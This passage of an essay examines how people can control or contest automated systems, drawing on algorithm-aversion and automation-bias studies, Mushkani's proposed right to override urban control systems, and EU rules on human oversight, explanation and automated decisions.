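Users who had no part in the design may still be able to adjust the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how much this matters to people. Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised maths test and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

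When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. About three-quarters chose it if they could move each forecast by up to ten points, or could change ten of the twenty forecasts. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with about 70% when they could. That share was almost the same whether the limit was ten points, five or two. People who could make adjustments also made better forecasts, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, participants who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model.

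These results support giving people some control, but they also show how little control a company has to give to win acceptance. Adjusting a forecast by two points on a hundred-point scale hardly changes it. A carmaker could offer a choice between two nearly identical braking settings, and its customers might feel much better about the brakes. Unlike a driver whose car brakes for her, the participants could reject the model altogether and faced no physical danger.

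Later experiments suggest that the timing of control matters. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) confirmed that people use an algorithm more readily when they can adjust its output. Letting them influence how it was configured beforehand had only a limited effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) also mostly confirmed the original finding, though they had some difficulty reproducing it. In their experiments, people became more willing to use a model if they could choose the type of algorithm, but not if they could choose which information went into it. Control over both the process and the result worked no better than control over one of them.

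Settings chosen in advance may therefore do less for acceptance than a chance to correct the result. They are still worth including, because a setting can give a user real power without making her like the system more. Its value depends on whether it changes something she cares about and whether she can tell what it does. The Tesla drivers could choose "Mad Max" but had to discover on the road what it meant.

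Eskandar's participants wanted both to choose the car's emergency responses at home, through a phone app, and to confirm or veto each step during the emergency itself. They expected people to forget settings they seldom needed, so they wanted to be able to review them in the app. They did not decide whose settings should apply when several people share the car.

A passenger who feels anxious on a long trip can confirm each step, but a driver can't do so in the second before a collision or after a stroke. In those cases, people can have a say only by choosing in advance. An older driver could decide, while well, whether the Dublin co-pilot should ring her daughter as well as an ambulance. She has a much weaker claim to decide whether the car may stop when she loses consciousness, because other people are on the road.

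### A public right to interrupt

Some systems affect too many people for each person to have their own setting. A pedestrian cannot choose how long everyone waits at the traffic lights. In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) proposes a way for a city to interrupt automated traffic signals, power distribution and building controls. An interruption keeps the system running but replaces the automated policy with a simpler one that engineers have tested beforehand, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a walk phase in every cycle.

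| Level | Who may act | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator's duty engineers | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| 2 | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | A civic board that includes community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

The fairness measure compares the harm to a group with the harm to everyone else. In a power shortage, it is the share of the group's normal demand that goes unmet, divided by the same share for other customers. If people who depend on medical equipment lose 6% of their supply and others lose 4%, the ratio is 1.5. Mushkani suggests a starting threshold of 1.2. Other default triggers are a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 per hour and a group lacking accessible service for a total of 30 minutes in a day. Because these figures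 express value judgments, each city would set its own after public deliberation.

That deliberation is part of what Mushkani calls a deliberative audit. Before the system starts, the city agrees which services need protection, and officials and community groups rehearse possible failures together. The software then runs in "shadow mode", making decisions that nobody carries out, so people can check the alarms. The city must approve the launch and publish its reasons, the thresholds and the fallback plans. After an incident, it investigates the causes without assigning blame and publishes a report.

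Mushkani tried the thresholds and fallbacks in three simulations:

- **Power cuts.** The total shortfall stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours, but the ratio of harm between protected customers and everyone else fell from 5.61 to 0.69.
- **Heating.** Staff at a community centre overrode an evening temperature cut while older people were still in the building. This removed two hours of discomfort and used 77 kilowatt-hours more energy, an increase of about 1%.
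- **Traffic lights.** The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds.

All the data are synthetic, so these figures are not forecasts for any city. They also follow largely from the set-up. The original power controller put protected customers at a disadvantage, and the fallback limited how unequal the cuts could be, so the drop in inequality is unsurprising. More importantly, the simulated power and traffic systems switched to the fallback automatically when a measure crossed its threshold, without an official having to notice a problem or a board having to agree that there was one. The simulations therefore tested the fallback policies but hardly tested the right to override.

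The power simulation also shows that an override can move harm from one group to another. The energy that other customers went without rose from about 27 to 62 megawatt-hours. This shift may well be right if the protected customers rely on medical equipment, but the customers who lose more power would also want a hearing.

Residents have less power under this proposal than its name suggests. Any resident may request an override, but only the engineers, the official or the board can order one. Spiekermann and Pallas give the "right for the last word" to the individual, but an individual right would be unworkable for traffic lights that thousands of people share. A resident's influence depends on who sits on the board and whether the board has to answer requests. Still, Mushkani points out that existing rules don't fully specify who outside the operator may interrupt a system, and the proposal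 would give outsiders that power.

The procedure is far too slow for a single emergency stop, but a similar one could work for a whole model of car. If a software update caused more false activations than an agreed limit, a regulator could make the manufacturer restore the previous version while a board that included drivers, cyclists and pedestrians examined the evidence. Drivers could then get a design changed after its engineers considered it finished, as Feenberg hopes users will.

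### Can overseers catch mistakes?

All of Mushkani's levels depend on people noticing that something is wrong. People are often bad at this when the machine is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from artificial intelligence. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82% to about 46%. A lack of training does not explain the drop, because they assess this kind of image every day.

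In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. He also argued that such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that someone oversees it, and then blame that person when the system fails.

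Overseers do sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They also had information from the caller and the family's records. An overseer who sees only the score cannot check it. So oversight is more likely to work if the overseer has independent information, enough time, and an employer who does not punish disagreement.

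European law relies heavily on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. The experiment with radiologists suggests that awareness alone may not help much.

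This article has not yet taken effect for most of the systems it covers. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

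Even excellent oversight under Article 14 would not count as participation by the person affected. The organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers, who are usually its own staff. In a care home, a carer might be able to silence a fall sensor while the resident it monitors has no control over it. The carer may act in the resident's interest, which is valuable, but the resident gains a say only if she can ask the carer to intervene and the carer has to respond.

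### Explanations and appeals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, comes closer to giving people that power. It protects them from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

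The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. In 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025 it decided the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against her right to an explanation.

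The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Some businesses welcomed the proposal as a clarification, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that it would weaken one of the law's strongest safeguards. The contract change matters more in practice, because a company could then automate a decision just because that is cheaper, and the customer would have to rely on her right to contest the result.

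The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seemed reluctant to accept this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a Council compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Members of the European Parliament have proposed their own amendments, and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of those on data protection and online privacy. The existing Article 22 stays in force unless Parliament and the Council agree to replace it.

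Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a person made the final decision. Someone harmed by a decision who believes it affects her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the main elements of the decision and the part a high-risk system played in it. The right covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it may formally apply already. But it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't rely on it until December 2027.

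The right gives people knowledge but not the power to change the decision, which they must seek under Article 22 or another law. It also helps only people who know that a system was involved. Another part of the Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. An older person left off a telephone list by a computer model might then at least learn that the list exists, if the law counts that model as high-risk.

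Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, including road traffic management and electricity supply, so it does not cover the systems that Mushkani studied. Under Article 14, a city's engineers will be able to stop a faulty traffic controller, but a pedestrian it keeps waiting has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Drivers get little from any of these articles. The AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law, and the Commission only has to take requirements such as human oversight into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Few lawyers would call emergency braking a decision with legal or similarly significant effects under Article 22. The article more plausibly covers a car that won't start because its detector indicates that the driver is drunk, but a law that required the detector could authorise the decision.

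Joanna Peyrache would have found her car's data more useful than a right to contest its braking. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles owners of connected products, including cars, to data that the manufacturer can readily obtain. Whether that includes a full record of a single false stop depends on what the car stores and sends.

People can also gain power by combining their data. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers have used data requests to defend their rights as workers. In a case some of them brought, a Dutch appeal court found in 2023 that human involvement in certain dismissals had been little more than symbolic. The same page reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's package would weaken workers' data rights. Drivers who suspect a brake fault could pool their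 records in the same way, which would give them better evidence than separate stories in a Facebook group.
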